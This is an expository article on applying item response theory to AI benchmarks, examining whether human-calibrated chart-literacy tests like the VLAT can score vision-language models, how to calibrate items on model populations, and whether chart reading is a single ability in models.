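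Studies of text exams have found similar mismatches. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 language models on reading, history and economics questions from NAEP. It compared the probability each model assigned to the correct option with the success rate IRT predicts for an average student. Most correlations were weak. For some fourth-grade history items they were significantly negative, meaning the models were more confident on items that were harder for children. These results are a best case, because the paper had already adjusted the models' probabilities to resemble the human answers as closely as possible.

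Scoring models with human difficulties requires the distances between items to match, as well as their order. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on which GPT-3.5's item difficulties correlated with human ones at 0.83 but were typically off by 1.90, although the items ranged only from −2 to 2. In the paper's own experiment with 15 fraction problems, difficulties from a reasoning version of Gemini 3.0 Flash had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with human ones when the model was told to answer like a typical student. The correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when each prompt listed the skills that an imagined student had or lacked. Such prompts can help people pilot exams without students, but they don't justify using human difficulties to score models, because a model that has been told which skills to lack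 is no longer showing its own ability.

### Testing for differential item functioning

If models succeed on an item more often than people do, the item may have DIF or the models may be more able. Researchers commonly distinguish between these explanations by using anchor items, which they have reason to believe are equally difficult for both groups.

The researcher first fits the Rasch model separately to the people's and the models' answers, setting each group's average ability to zero. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0 among people and −1.5 among models. If the anchors are equally difficult for both groups, the difference must come from the models' higher average ability. Adding 1.5 to every difficulty in the models' results puts both groups on the same scale. Suppose also that 10% of people of average ability answer a trick item correctly, so its difficulty among people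 is 2.2. If its difficulty among models is −3.5, adding 1.5 gives −2.0. The item is therefore 4.2 units easier for models than for people of equal ability.

To see what such an item does to a score, add it to four anchors with difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. A model answers the trick item and two of the four anchors correctly. The Rasch model then gives these ability estimates, without a prior:

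| Treatment of the trick item | Right answers | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, 2.2 | 3 of 5 | 0.94 |
| Model difficulty, −2.0 | 3 of 5 | 0.12 |
| Left out | 2 of 4 | 0.00 |

If human abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the model ranks above 83% of people when the human difficulty is used and above 55% when the model difficulty is used. A single item causes less error on a longer test. On a 53-item test whose other items are of medium difficulty, one such item would raise the estimate by less than 0.1, but ten would raise it by roughly 0.8. Errors from items with DIF in opposite directions can also cancel out, in which case the total score would give a reasonable ability estimate even though the parameters of many items were wrong.

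A DIF test on charts would need many more models than most studies include. With 15 models, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√15, or 0.52, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. After adding the error for 191 people, an item's difficulty would have to differ between people and models by more than about one unit to be statistically significant.

Small or lopsided samples also make another common DIF test less reliable. This test uses logistic regression to predict right answers from ability and group, and the group coefficient is the DIF, measured in log-odds. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) applied it to stronger and weaker students and reported a coefficient of 76.61 for one exam question, which is too large to be a real difference in difficulty. Such values usually appear when nearly everyone in one group gets the question right, or nearly everyone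 gets it wrong.

Choosing anchors is a deeper problem, because a researcher needs to know which items are free of DIF before testing for it. Anchors also cannot reveal a shift that affects every item equally. If the VLAT's time limit makes every item 0.5 units harder for people, the anchors shift too, so the whole difference is counted as ability and the models appear 0.5 units better at reading charts.

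### Evidence that item difficulties shift

The clearest evidence of DIF on charts comes from a second experiment by Lee and colleagues. They built a 48-item version of the VLAT, called the CVLAT, whose charts contradict well-known facts. A bar chart might show South Korea with a larger population than China. Each question offers one answer that matches the chart and another that is true. Thirty people took the test without being told that the data was false, and each of them mostly chose the answers that matched the charts. After correction for guessing, their average score was statistically equivalent to the human average on the VLAT.

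The models reacted very differently:

| Respondent | VLAT, correct | CVLAT, follows the chart |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.0% | 27.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 58.4% | 56.3% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and the average person scored almost the same on the VLAT, but their scores differed by 23 percentage points on the CVLAT. The model could read most of the CVLAT charts, because it chose the answer shown in the chart 73.1% of the time when neutral placeholders replaced the revealing names. The conflict between the charts and known facts therefore made the items harder for this model than for people with a similar VLAT score.

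The difficulties also differed between models. Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B were less than two points apart on the VLAT but almost 29 points apart on the CVLAT. No single set of item difficulties, whether measured on people or on other models, fits both. The CVLAT is an extreme case, since few real charts contradict common knowledge. But the original VLAT's data mostly agree with the facts, so common knowledge could make its items easier for models than their human difficulties imply.

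Translating a test can also shift its item difficulties, at least on text benchmarks. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave translated maths problems and general-knowledge questions to about 100 language models. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language and used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. They found significant DIF in 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items, relative to the English version. The average shift on the maths test was 1.14 units, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 76% or 24%.

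Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. Under the 2PL, agreement between languages on the maths items was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. If chart items behave similarly, the human discriminations are the riskiest parameters to reuse for models. An item that sharply separates good human readers from bad ones would count heavily in a model's score even if it barely separates good models from bad ones.

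Chart tests can lose their psychometric properties even when they move from one group of people to another. Researchers adapted the Mini-VLAT for Ghana by changing the datasets' content while keeping the chart types and task structure, but in three large studies the new version was not psychometrically equivalent to the original. Other adaptations have been more successful. *Improving Low-Vision Chart Accessibility via On-Cursor Visual Context* (2026) cites a Ukrainian version that significantly improved the accuracy of the assessment. Equivalence between human populations therefore needs checking each time, and the gap between people and models is likely to be wider.

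### Should models have their own tests?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests made for AI. They compare using human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may produce a number, but it does not measure a pulse. The item parameters of a human test fit a particular population, which does not include language models. The trait may not carry over either, because researchers defined traits such as personality by observing how people differ, and models may differ in other ways.

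Their central requirement is measurement invariance. A test is invariant if the probability of any set of answers depends only on the trait, and not on which group the respondent belongs to:

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

Differential item functioning (DIF) in even one item violates full measurement invariance. Weaker forms of invariance require only some of the parameters to be equal. Researchers often check for invariance with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether each item has the same relationship to the trait in both groups.

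The argument is strongest for personality questionnaires, from which Sühr and colleagues take their main example. A model that always picks the same option can get an average personality profile, because many questionnaires reverse the wording of some items. Chart questions have right answers, so even if the VLAT is not invariant, a score of 95% means that the model answered 95% of its questions correctly under those conditions. It does not show that the model has the same general skill as a person with that score.

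Human tests also remain useful for ranking models. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that rankings on AI benchmarks often hold when the test items change, even when the scores change. Lee and colleagues' chart results fit this pattern. Most of the 15 models scored lower on the VLAT with randomized data, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94. Between the VLAT and the CVLAT, it is 0.88. Sühr and colleagues warn that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. These 15 models come from six companies, so their rankings were more stable than that warning would suggest, although all three tests use the same types of chart.

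Testing people also helps explain why many models scored low on the CVLAT. The results from the 30 people who took it showed that the charts were readable and that people normally followed them, so the models scored low not only because the items were hard or confusing. A company deciding whether a model can replace a human chart reader also needs to know how people do on the same questions.

Human tests are best used to report the success rates of people and models side by side for each item, under conditions as similar as possible. The evidence does not support using human item parameters to calculate a model's ability, because too many items change in relative difficulty between people and models, and no published set of anchor items for charts could correct for this.

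Difficulties for models would have to be estimated from models' own answers, which requires choosing a sample of models. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether a model counts as one individual or as a population, since different prompts can make it answer like different people. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are based on a very small number of pre-trained models.

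## How would chart questions be calibrated on models instead?

Researchers could calibrate chart questions on models much as they do on people, by fitting an item response model to the answers of many different models. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes such answers for the chart benchmark CharXiv, in a response matrix covering 37 vision-language models and 5,000 items about 1,000 charts from scientific papers. Each chart has four descriptive questions, such as how many entries the legend has, and one that requires reasoning about the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 79.6% correct, and two of the weakest models scored about 26%. The models date from 2024, so the matrix illustrates the method but does not show what current models can do.

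The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose models that differ widely in ability. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, divided a public ranking of language models into intervals, took one model from each, and added a few from the top and bottom.
2. Fix the administration, which includes the prompt, the decoding settings, the number of runs and the scoring rule. For CharXiv, GPT-4o graded the descriptive answers against a rubric, while answers to the reasoning questions had to match the key exactly.
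3. Build the response matrix. CharXiv's has 185,000 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and none are empty.
4. Set aside the items that every model or no model solves.
5. Fit an item response model, with priors on the item parameters.
6. Check that the model fits and that its estimates are stable.
7. Score new models from their answers, keeping the item parameters fixed.

Step 4 is necessary because, without a prior, an item that no model solves has no finite difficulty estimate, just as a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, left out 27 of 500 programming tasks, which no system had solved, and then fitted a 2PL to the results of 166 AI coding agents.

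Unsolved items are worth keeping in reserve because a stronger model may solve them later, but someone should check them first. One CharXiv item, a question about the labels in a chart's legend, has a solve rate of 0%. The model Reka-Flash gave all three labels in the right order but scored zero. Its answer differs from the key only by a stray quotation mark in the key, so the grading is probably at fault.

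For step 6, Sun and colleagues used three standard checks that their Bayesian computation had settled on stable estimates, and tested how much the results changed when they left out part of the data. But stable estimates can still be far from the truth. Bulut, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) recommend a more demanding check in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Researchers simulate answers from their own fitted model, estimate the parameters again from these answers, and compare the new estimates with the original values.

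### Many items and few respondents

Calibration on people usually involves many respondents and few items, and calibration on models reverses this. Under the Rasch model with N respondents, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best 2/√N, which is 0.14 for the VLAT's 191 people and 0.33 for CharXiv's 37 models. With J items, the standard error of a respondent's ability is at best 2/√J, which is 0.27 for the VLAT's 53 items and 0.03 for CharXiv's 5,000. The CharXiv matrix therefore gives precise estimates of the models' abilities, at least if the five answers about each chart are independent, but only rough estimates of the items' difficulties.

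The errors are larger for hard items, and larger still if researchers also estimate discrimination. The table assumes that the models' abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution, and that each item has a true discrimination of 1.

| True difficulty | Models | Rasch: error of b | 2PL: error of b | 2PL: error of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
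| 2 | 191 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

An item with a difficulty of 2 would have a solve rate of about 16%, or six right answers among 37 models. One CharXiv item with this solve rate asks for the approximate difference between two values on a chart. With only six right answers, the 2PL estimates both how hard the item is and how sharply success rises with ability, and one lucky answer from a weak model can change both estimates. The Rasch model estimates only the difficulty, so the standard error of that estimate is about half as large, but the estimate has some bias if discrimination varies between items.

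Noisy discrimination estimates are particularly harmful when researchers use them to pick items. Suppose that all 5,000 items have a true discrimination of 1 and medium difficulty. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.43, the 50 highest would average about 2.15. Item information depends on the square of the discrimination, so a test made of those 50 items would appear 4.6 times as informative as it is. The calculated standard errors of the ability estimates would be less than half their true size.

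Strong priors are a compromise between the two models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted a 2PL with hierarchical priors, which means they also estimated each parameter's typical value and spread from the data. The prior then pulls each item's estimates towards the typical values. If discriminations were typically 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a medium-difficulty item with a discrimination estimated at 2.0 from its 37 answers alone would end up at about 1.3.

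The Rasch model may be good enough for ranking models that all take the same items. In Bulut's data, the 2PL fit better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from the Rasch model. That result comes from coding tasks, and it is weak evidence about adaptive tests, where the discriminations also determine which items a model receives.

### How many models are enough?

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) offer a rule of thumb in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, based on simulations with 100 items. When answers were scored right or wrong, the Rasch model needed at least 64 respondents and the 2PL about 128 to approach the accuracy of a method that uses probabilities. This rule is lenient, because with 64 respondents the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 0.25. Truong and colleagues also note that 100 people are typically too few for IRT in human testing.

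Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger simulation, with 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods that researchers have used on such benchmarks. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster alternatives could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Bulut also cites their finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

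CharXiv has 37 models, which is barely above that number and well below 64. Some are closely related, such as the three versions of InternVL2, so the set may provide less evidence than 37 unrelated models would. A Rasch model with priors would be a sensible choice for this matrix, but researchers should not rely on the estimated difficulty of any single item.

Ability estimates can be fairly good even when the item estimates are poor. If the difficulty estimates for 41 items each have an independent error of 0.33, their average is off by only about 0.33/√41, or 0.05, and a new model's ability estimate shifts by a similar amount. Averaging does not reduce errors that all go in the same direction, such as the inflated discrimination estimates of items that researchers picked because those estimates were high.

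### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

A person answering a question once is either right or wrong, but researchers can also estimate a model's probability of answering correctly. On multiple-choice items, they can read the probability that some models assign to each option. For other items, they can run the model many times and calculate its success rate.

Suppose a model with a known ability of 1 has a 62% chance of solving an item. Under the Rasch model, σ(1 − b) = 0.62, so the item's difficulty, b, is 0.51. If the 62% is off by one percentage point, the difficulty is off by about 0.04. Estimating the difficulty from a single right-or-wrong answer by the same model would give a standard error of about 2. When Truong and colleagues simulated probabilities with errors of about one percentage point, two respondents were enough for the Rasch model to recover the difficulties almost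 perfectly.

Two real models would not be enough, because this simulation assumes that every model follows the Rasch curve exactly. If GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had equal ability, their success rates of 1% and 96% on Seto and colleagues' map comparison would imply two difficulties for it, almost 8 units apart. More runs of the same two models would measure the disagreement more precisely, but other models would have to be tested to find out which of the two is unusual.

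The same problem limits what Sun and colleagues could learn from their 12 models, each of which attempted every item up to 32 times. For an item with a success rate near 50%, 384 answers give a standard error of 0.10. If the item's difficulty for each model varies around its general difficulty with a standard deviation of 1, using only 12 models adds an error of 1/√12, or 0.29, for a total of 0.31. More runs per model could not bring the error below 0.29. Sun and colleagues concluded from leave-one-out tests that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. Such tests can show whether one model has too much influence, but a different set of 12 could still give different difficulties.

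Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine probabilities and right-or-wrong answers in one 2PL. Their method, fractional-response IRT, scores each answer with the usual formula for zeros and ones but lets the answer be any number in between. If y is the answer and P is the probability predicted by the 2PL, the fit minimizes the sum of

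−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

over all the answers. In their simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 respondents with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 of the second kind. Adding a few respondents with right-or-wrong answers to a sample with probabilities made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers the same weight. For every type of answer, the errors shrank in proportion to 1/√N as the number of respondents grew.

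When Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to MMLU, a text benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, 22 of the models had both right-or-wrong answers and the probabilities they gave to the correct options. The right-or-wrong answers tended to produce higher ability estimates for these models. A model that assigns 60% to the correct option and always picks its most probable option scores 1 in the right-or-wrong data but 0.6 in the probability data. Differences in prompts and model versions may also have contributed. A response matrix should therefore mix the two types of data only after they have been compared on models that have both.

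CharXiv's questions have no fixed answer options for a model to assign probabilities to. Many commercial models also don't provide such probabilities, and models that reason before answering have no single probability available at the start. For chart questions, the practical way to get a score finer than 0 or 1 from each model is usually to run it on the same question several times.

### Scoring new models with fewer questions

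A calibrated item bank can make later tests much shorter. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a public leaderboard's records of how more than 3,000 language models answered five text benchmarks. They removed items that more than 95% of models solved and those where success was almost unrelated to a model's total score. They then fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of 90% of the language models and kept the other 10% for testing.

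The ATLAS system splits its items into sets of at least 100 and calibrates each set separately, because fitting thousands of items at once would have taken too much computation. Each set then has its own scale, but the same models answered all the items, so ATLAS can use them to convert the scales into a common one. The same approach could work for CharXiv, where all 37 models answered every item.

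To score a new model, ATLAS selects items adaptively, as the adaptive VLAT does for people, but it picks at random from the five most informative items so that different models don't all get the same few. The test stops when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, though every model gets at least 30 items and at most 500.

On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 items, ATLAS used 41 items on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by a mean of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 randomly chosen items. The advantage in accuracy was smaller when Li and colleagues converted the abilities into percentages of correct answers. The mean error was then 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items, so the main benefit was the shorter test.

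For the 41-item result, testing stopped at a standard error of 0.1. If that figure were accurate and the errors were normally distributed, the mean error would be about 0.08, half of what Li and colleagues observed. The standard error could be too small because discriminations were overestimated or because items were linked, and the short test also used a different estimation method from the whole bank. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the mean error was only 0.064 with the same threshold. Anyone using an adaptive test on charts should compare its standard errors with how far its results differ from those of the full test.

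Li and colleagues also tested whether the item parameters work for unfamiliar models, using the ARC science questions as their only benchmark. In one test, they calibrated the items without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then scored that family. The mean ability error was 0.091, barely above the 0.084 for a random split. In the other, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and scored 322 later ones, and the error was 0.126. The second test is closer to how developers would use a calibrated chart test, since they would want to score future models. Both results are encouraging, but one model family and one text benchmark provide little evidence about vision-language models.

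Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on only 102 language models. They used it on six text benchmarks to follow six other models during training, and excluded relatives of those models from the calibration. Each test had a fixed number of items. They judged the method by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same capability. This is a stricter check than agreement with the full item bank's score, which a method could reproduce perfectly even if that score measured the wrong thing.

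With 10 items per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking's predicted ranks were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method. With 143 items, the average errors were 8.6 places for Fluid Benchmarking and 8.7 for another earlier method. Adaptive selection thus helped most when the test was very short. The results also suggest that about 100 models can be enough for useful ability estimates, even if many item parameters are imprecise.

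### Strong models and the ceiling

Measuring a model that answers nearly every question correctly takes a very long test. The table shows how many items with a discrimination of 1 are needed for a standard error of 0.3.

| Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 70 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 234 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

The VLAT has 53 items, so it could not measure a model at 95% this precisely. CharXiv has enough items to do so even at 99%. But a model much stronger than the 37 in the matrix would solve most of the items that they solved, so its ability estimate would depend on the hardest items, whose difficulties the matrix determines least precisely, and on those that no model solved, whose difficulties come entirely from the prior. Researchers would have to recalibrate the hard items with newer models before using them to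 compare the strongest systems.

Test designers could also write new items at difficulty levels where the bank has few. Sun and colleagues examined 25 text and coding benchmarks and found that many had large gaps between the difficulties of neighbouring items. A model can improve within such a gap without its score visibly changing. They used a program, BenchFill, to rewrite existing items to a target difficulty. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. For charts, a program would have to change the image or the question without making the chart misleading or the answer ambiguous.

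### Finding faulty items

Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong and a model scores 95%, the keys may account for more than half of its lost points. Calibration on models can help find wrong keys because stronger models often do worse than weaker ones on the affected items.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven text benchmarks. To avoid near-duplicates, they chose models whose answers correlated below 0.8 with those of every other model chosen. For each item, they fitted one curve on which the chance of matching the key rises towards 100% with ability, and another on which it falls towards zero. They treated an item as more suspicious the better the second curve fitted compared with the first. Of the 200 most suspicious items,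 95% had wrong keys.

This precision is probably somewhat overstated. Land and Bikel's method flags items on which strong models disagree with the key, and they had GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. An error shared by the strong models could therefore count as a successful detection. Much of the method's success also comes from simply counting how often the best models disagree with the key. When Land and Bikel ranked items only by how often the ten best models did so, 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys.

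Strong models can make the same mistake on a chart question even when the answer key is right. The stacked area chart on which GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 never found the extreme value may be an example. If weaker models sometimes got that question right by guessing, the method would flag it as mislabelled. A person looking at the chart can tell a wrong key from a shared mistake, so a human should review flagged questions before anyone deletes them.

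The curves also require more models than many chart studies have. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) avoid estimating item parameters. For each pair of items, they measure how well success on one predicts success on the other, allowing only predictions that rise or stay level. They put items with weak or reversed relationships to most of the others at the top of the list for review. The method was among the best at ranking faulty items above sound ones on three text benchmarks and two human tests. It is designed for data with few respondents and many items, so it suits CharXiv's 37 models better than the curves do.

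### The VLAT has no known calibration on models

No published calibration of the VLAT's items on a population of models is known. Researchers have applied IRT to vision-language models on other material, for example in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026). Khan used items from the VLAT and four other graph tests in *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty* (2026), but asked a single model, GPT-4.1-nano, to predict what percentage of people would answer each item correctly. The root-mean-square error on the 46 test items was 33 percentage points. Human success rates on the VLAT have a standard deviation of about 26 points, so predicting the average for every item might well have worked better. Even perfect predictions would only give the items' difficulty for people, which often differs from their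 difficulty for models.

Calibrating the VLAT on models would not take an unusual amount of computation. If 64 models answered all 53 items ten times each, they would produce 33,920 replies, and Lee and colleagues collected almost three times as many from 15 models. Finding 64 sufficiently different models that still make enough mistakes would be harder, since the strongest ones now make very few. Weaker models make more mistakes and could help calibrate the easy items, but they would add little information about the few items that still separate the strongest models.

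## Is chart reading one ability in models?

A calibrated item bank gives each vision-language model a single ability estimate, θ, whatever mixture of charts and tasks the bank contains. Under the 2PL, a model with a higher θ than another has a better chance of success on every item, because all the discriminations are positive. If one model were reliably better at maps and another at stacked bars, no pair of θ values could describe both results.

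Most chart questions take several steps, but a single ability score can still describe how models differ if the models that are best at finding values are also the best at calculating with them. If one model does better than another on some kinds of items but worse on others, that is evidence against a single ability.

### Testing for a single ability

The oldest methods for checking whether tests measure one ability start from correlations. Suppose many models take ten tests, and scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.7. The eigenvalues of the table of correlations divide the total variation, which is ten here, among separate patterns of strength and weakness. The first eigenvalue would be 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, and the other nine would be 0.3 each. A single factor (an underlying variable inferred from the correlations) would account for 73% of the variation.

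Chance also produces large eigenvalues. If 37 models took ten unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 2, not 1. Horn's parallel analysis corrects for this by generating random data of the same size and keeping only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. To test whether one ability is enough, a researcher can fit a one-ability IRT model, simulate answers from it, and compare the second eigenvalue of the real data with those of the simulations. If the real one is clearly larger, one ability is not enough to explain the data.

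Fit statistics compare the answers with the model's predictions directly. M2 uses the share of respondents who solve each item and the share who solve each pair of items. If the model is right, M2 should be close to its degrees of freedom, df. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) converts the excess into a measure that depends little on the number of respondents, N:

RMSEA = √((M2 − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

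By convention, an RMSEA below 0.05 is good, up to 0.08 acceptable, up to 0.10 marginal, and anything higher poor. These limits are lenient in large samples. With 3,000 respondents, M2 could be 8.5 times its expected value and the RMSEA would still be 0.05. A good RMSEA therefore means that departures from one ability are small on average, but it doesn't rule them out.

Researchers can also hide some of the answers, fit item response models with one ability and with several to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden answers better. Adding abilities nearly always improves the fit to the answers used for fitting, but it improves predictions of the hidden answers only if the added abilities capture real patterns in how the vision-language models answer.

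### Two traps

The first factor looks larger when the sample runs from very weak to very strong models. Suppose a model's skill with maps and its skill with stacked bars each consist of a shared general level plus a separate part with a variance of 1. If the general level has a variance of 9 across all models, the two skills correlate at 9/10, or 0.90. Among strong models only, the general level might have a variance of 0.5, and the correlation would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The 0.90 correlation is accurate for the full sample but is a poor guide to comparisons between the strongest models.

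Real data show some of this effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult text problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from the model's parameter count. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and correlated with model size (R² = 0.47). Kearns concludes that a general factor of this kind is best explained as a proxy for size. This conclusion is too strong, because larger models may simply be better at most things, and size leaves about half of the factor's variation unexplained.

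The other problem is that scoring answers as 0 or 1 can make one ability look like several. If one ability determined every answer perfectly, any model that solved a hard item would also solve every easier one. Two items that 90% of models solve would then correlate at 1, but an item that 90% solve and an item that 10% solve would correlate at only 0.11, the highest value possible for such a pair. A linear factor analysis would therefore put the easy and hard items on separate factors. Answers simulated from a one-ability model with the same item difficulties contain the same false factor, so they are a safer comparison than random data.

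Average scores can mislead in a similar way because they flatten out near zero and 100%. When Kearns stretched the ends of the scale with a logistic transformation, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred statistical model also includes model size, which he credits with removing the dominant factor. But the transformation alone gave nearly the same split, so the first factor's apparent dominance depended mostly on the scale of the scores.

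### Evidence for one ability from text benchmarks

The strongest evidence for a general ability comes from scores on whole benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, collected the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark's loading (its correlation with the factor) was above 0.76.

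This result supports using one number to summarize a language model's overall ability. It is weaker evidence about chart items, because averaging over a benchmark hides differences between its items and a sample of 156 models probably covers a wide range of ability. The factor also may not extend to images. Haznitrama and colleagues tested up to ten newer models on Raven's matrices, which involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7.

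When Li and colleagues built ATLAS, they tested the item-level fit of a one-ability model. The fit was good or acceptable on all five text benchmarks, with an RMSEA of 0.044 for grade-school maths, 0.048 for HellaSwag, 0.057 for WinoGrande, 0.060 for ARC and 0.069 for TruthfulQA. These figures are averages over subsets of items that they calibrated separately, so they did not use the M2 fit statistic to compare items from different subsets.

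Their filtering of the items also favoured this result, because it removed every item whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. Such an item may be faulty, but it may also measure a different skill. Suppose a test has 90 items on ordinary charts and ten on maps, the two skills are unrelated, and items of the same kind correlate with each other at 0.3. An ordinary item would then correlate with the total score at 0.55, and a map item at 0.07. The filter would remove all ten map items, and the remaining test would measure only one ability.

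Adding abilities also makes the parameters harder to estimate. Li and colleagues also calculated RMSEA for tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, and got values above 360 on every benchmark. Values that large suggest that the data could not determine so many parameters.

### Equal scores with different mistakes

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns that a single ability would miss in the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BBH items. Their latent space item response model extends the Rasch model with a two-dimensional map on which every model and every item has a position:

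P(correct) = σ(θ − b − d)

Here d is the distance between the model and the item. An item is easier for a nearby model than for an equally able model further away, so one model can have the advantage on some items and another model on others.

A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini and the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had almost the same score, with 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two models was right. Two models of equal ability could disagree this often by chance. If both answered 56% of the items correctly and all items were equally hard, they would disagree on 49% of them. If the item difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.3, they would disagree on about 37%, or roughly 2,100 items.

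The stronger evidence is that each model did better than the other on a different task. Phi answered 92.0% of the adjective-order questions correctly and DeepSeek 56.0%, but on geometric shapes Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. Each task has 250 items, so gaps of more than 30 points in opposite directions are not due to chance, and no single ability could produce them.

Some of these differences had little to do with skill. In a task about who is telling the truth, one model correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse, and both scored about 50%. Luo and colleagues therefore estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct, and recalculated the scores without this effect. Phi fell from rank 396 to 814, while DeepSeek rose from 344 to 97.

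Those two models are extreme cases. The median model moved 61 places, or only 22 when the effect of an answer could differ from task to task. The new ranks are not necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues ranked the models by two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, one using the options' letters and the other their text. A similar correction lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

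Differences between models remained even after allowing for the task and the correct answer. Luo and colleagues gave each of 100 sampled models a separate level for each of 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map then improved predictions of hidden answers in all ten trials. The typical probability these predictions assigned to the actual outcome rose only slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

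The VLAT could have the same problem with answer preferences, since 16 of its 53 items are true-or-false. Changing the order of the options, as Lee and colleagues did, averages out a preference for a letter or position, but not a preference for the word "True". A researcher who finds a second factor in VLAT answers should check whether it separates items whose correct answer is "True" from those whose correct answer is "False" before calling it a skill.

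### Image, text and the combination of both

Image tasks do not all seem to depend on one ability. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, tested 27 vision-language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on nine kinds of image task. Chart scores correlated at 0.90 with scores on general questions about images, and a cluster analysis grouped both with maths. Spatial reasoning, diagrams and reading text in photographs formed another group. Maths and spatial reasoning correlated at −0.19, with a 95% interval of about −0.54 to 0.21. A strong common ability would have made that correlation clearly positive.

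Extended reasoning also helped on some tasks and hurt on another. Joshi and colleagues compared models that reason at length before answering with their standard counterparts. The reasoning versions scored about 11% higher on charts and 37% higher on maths, in relative terms, but 54% lower on reading text in photographs. A chart question can require both reasoning and reading small labels, so extended reasoning might help a model on one chart item and hurt it on another, which the overall chart score would not show.

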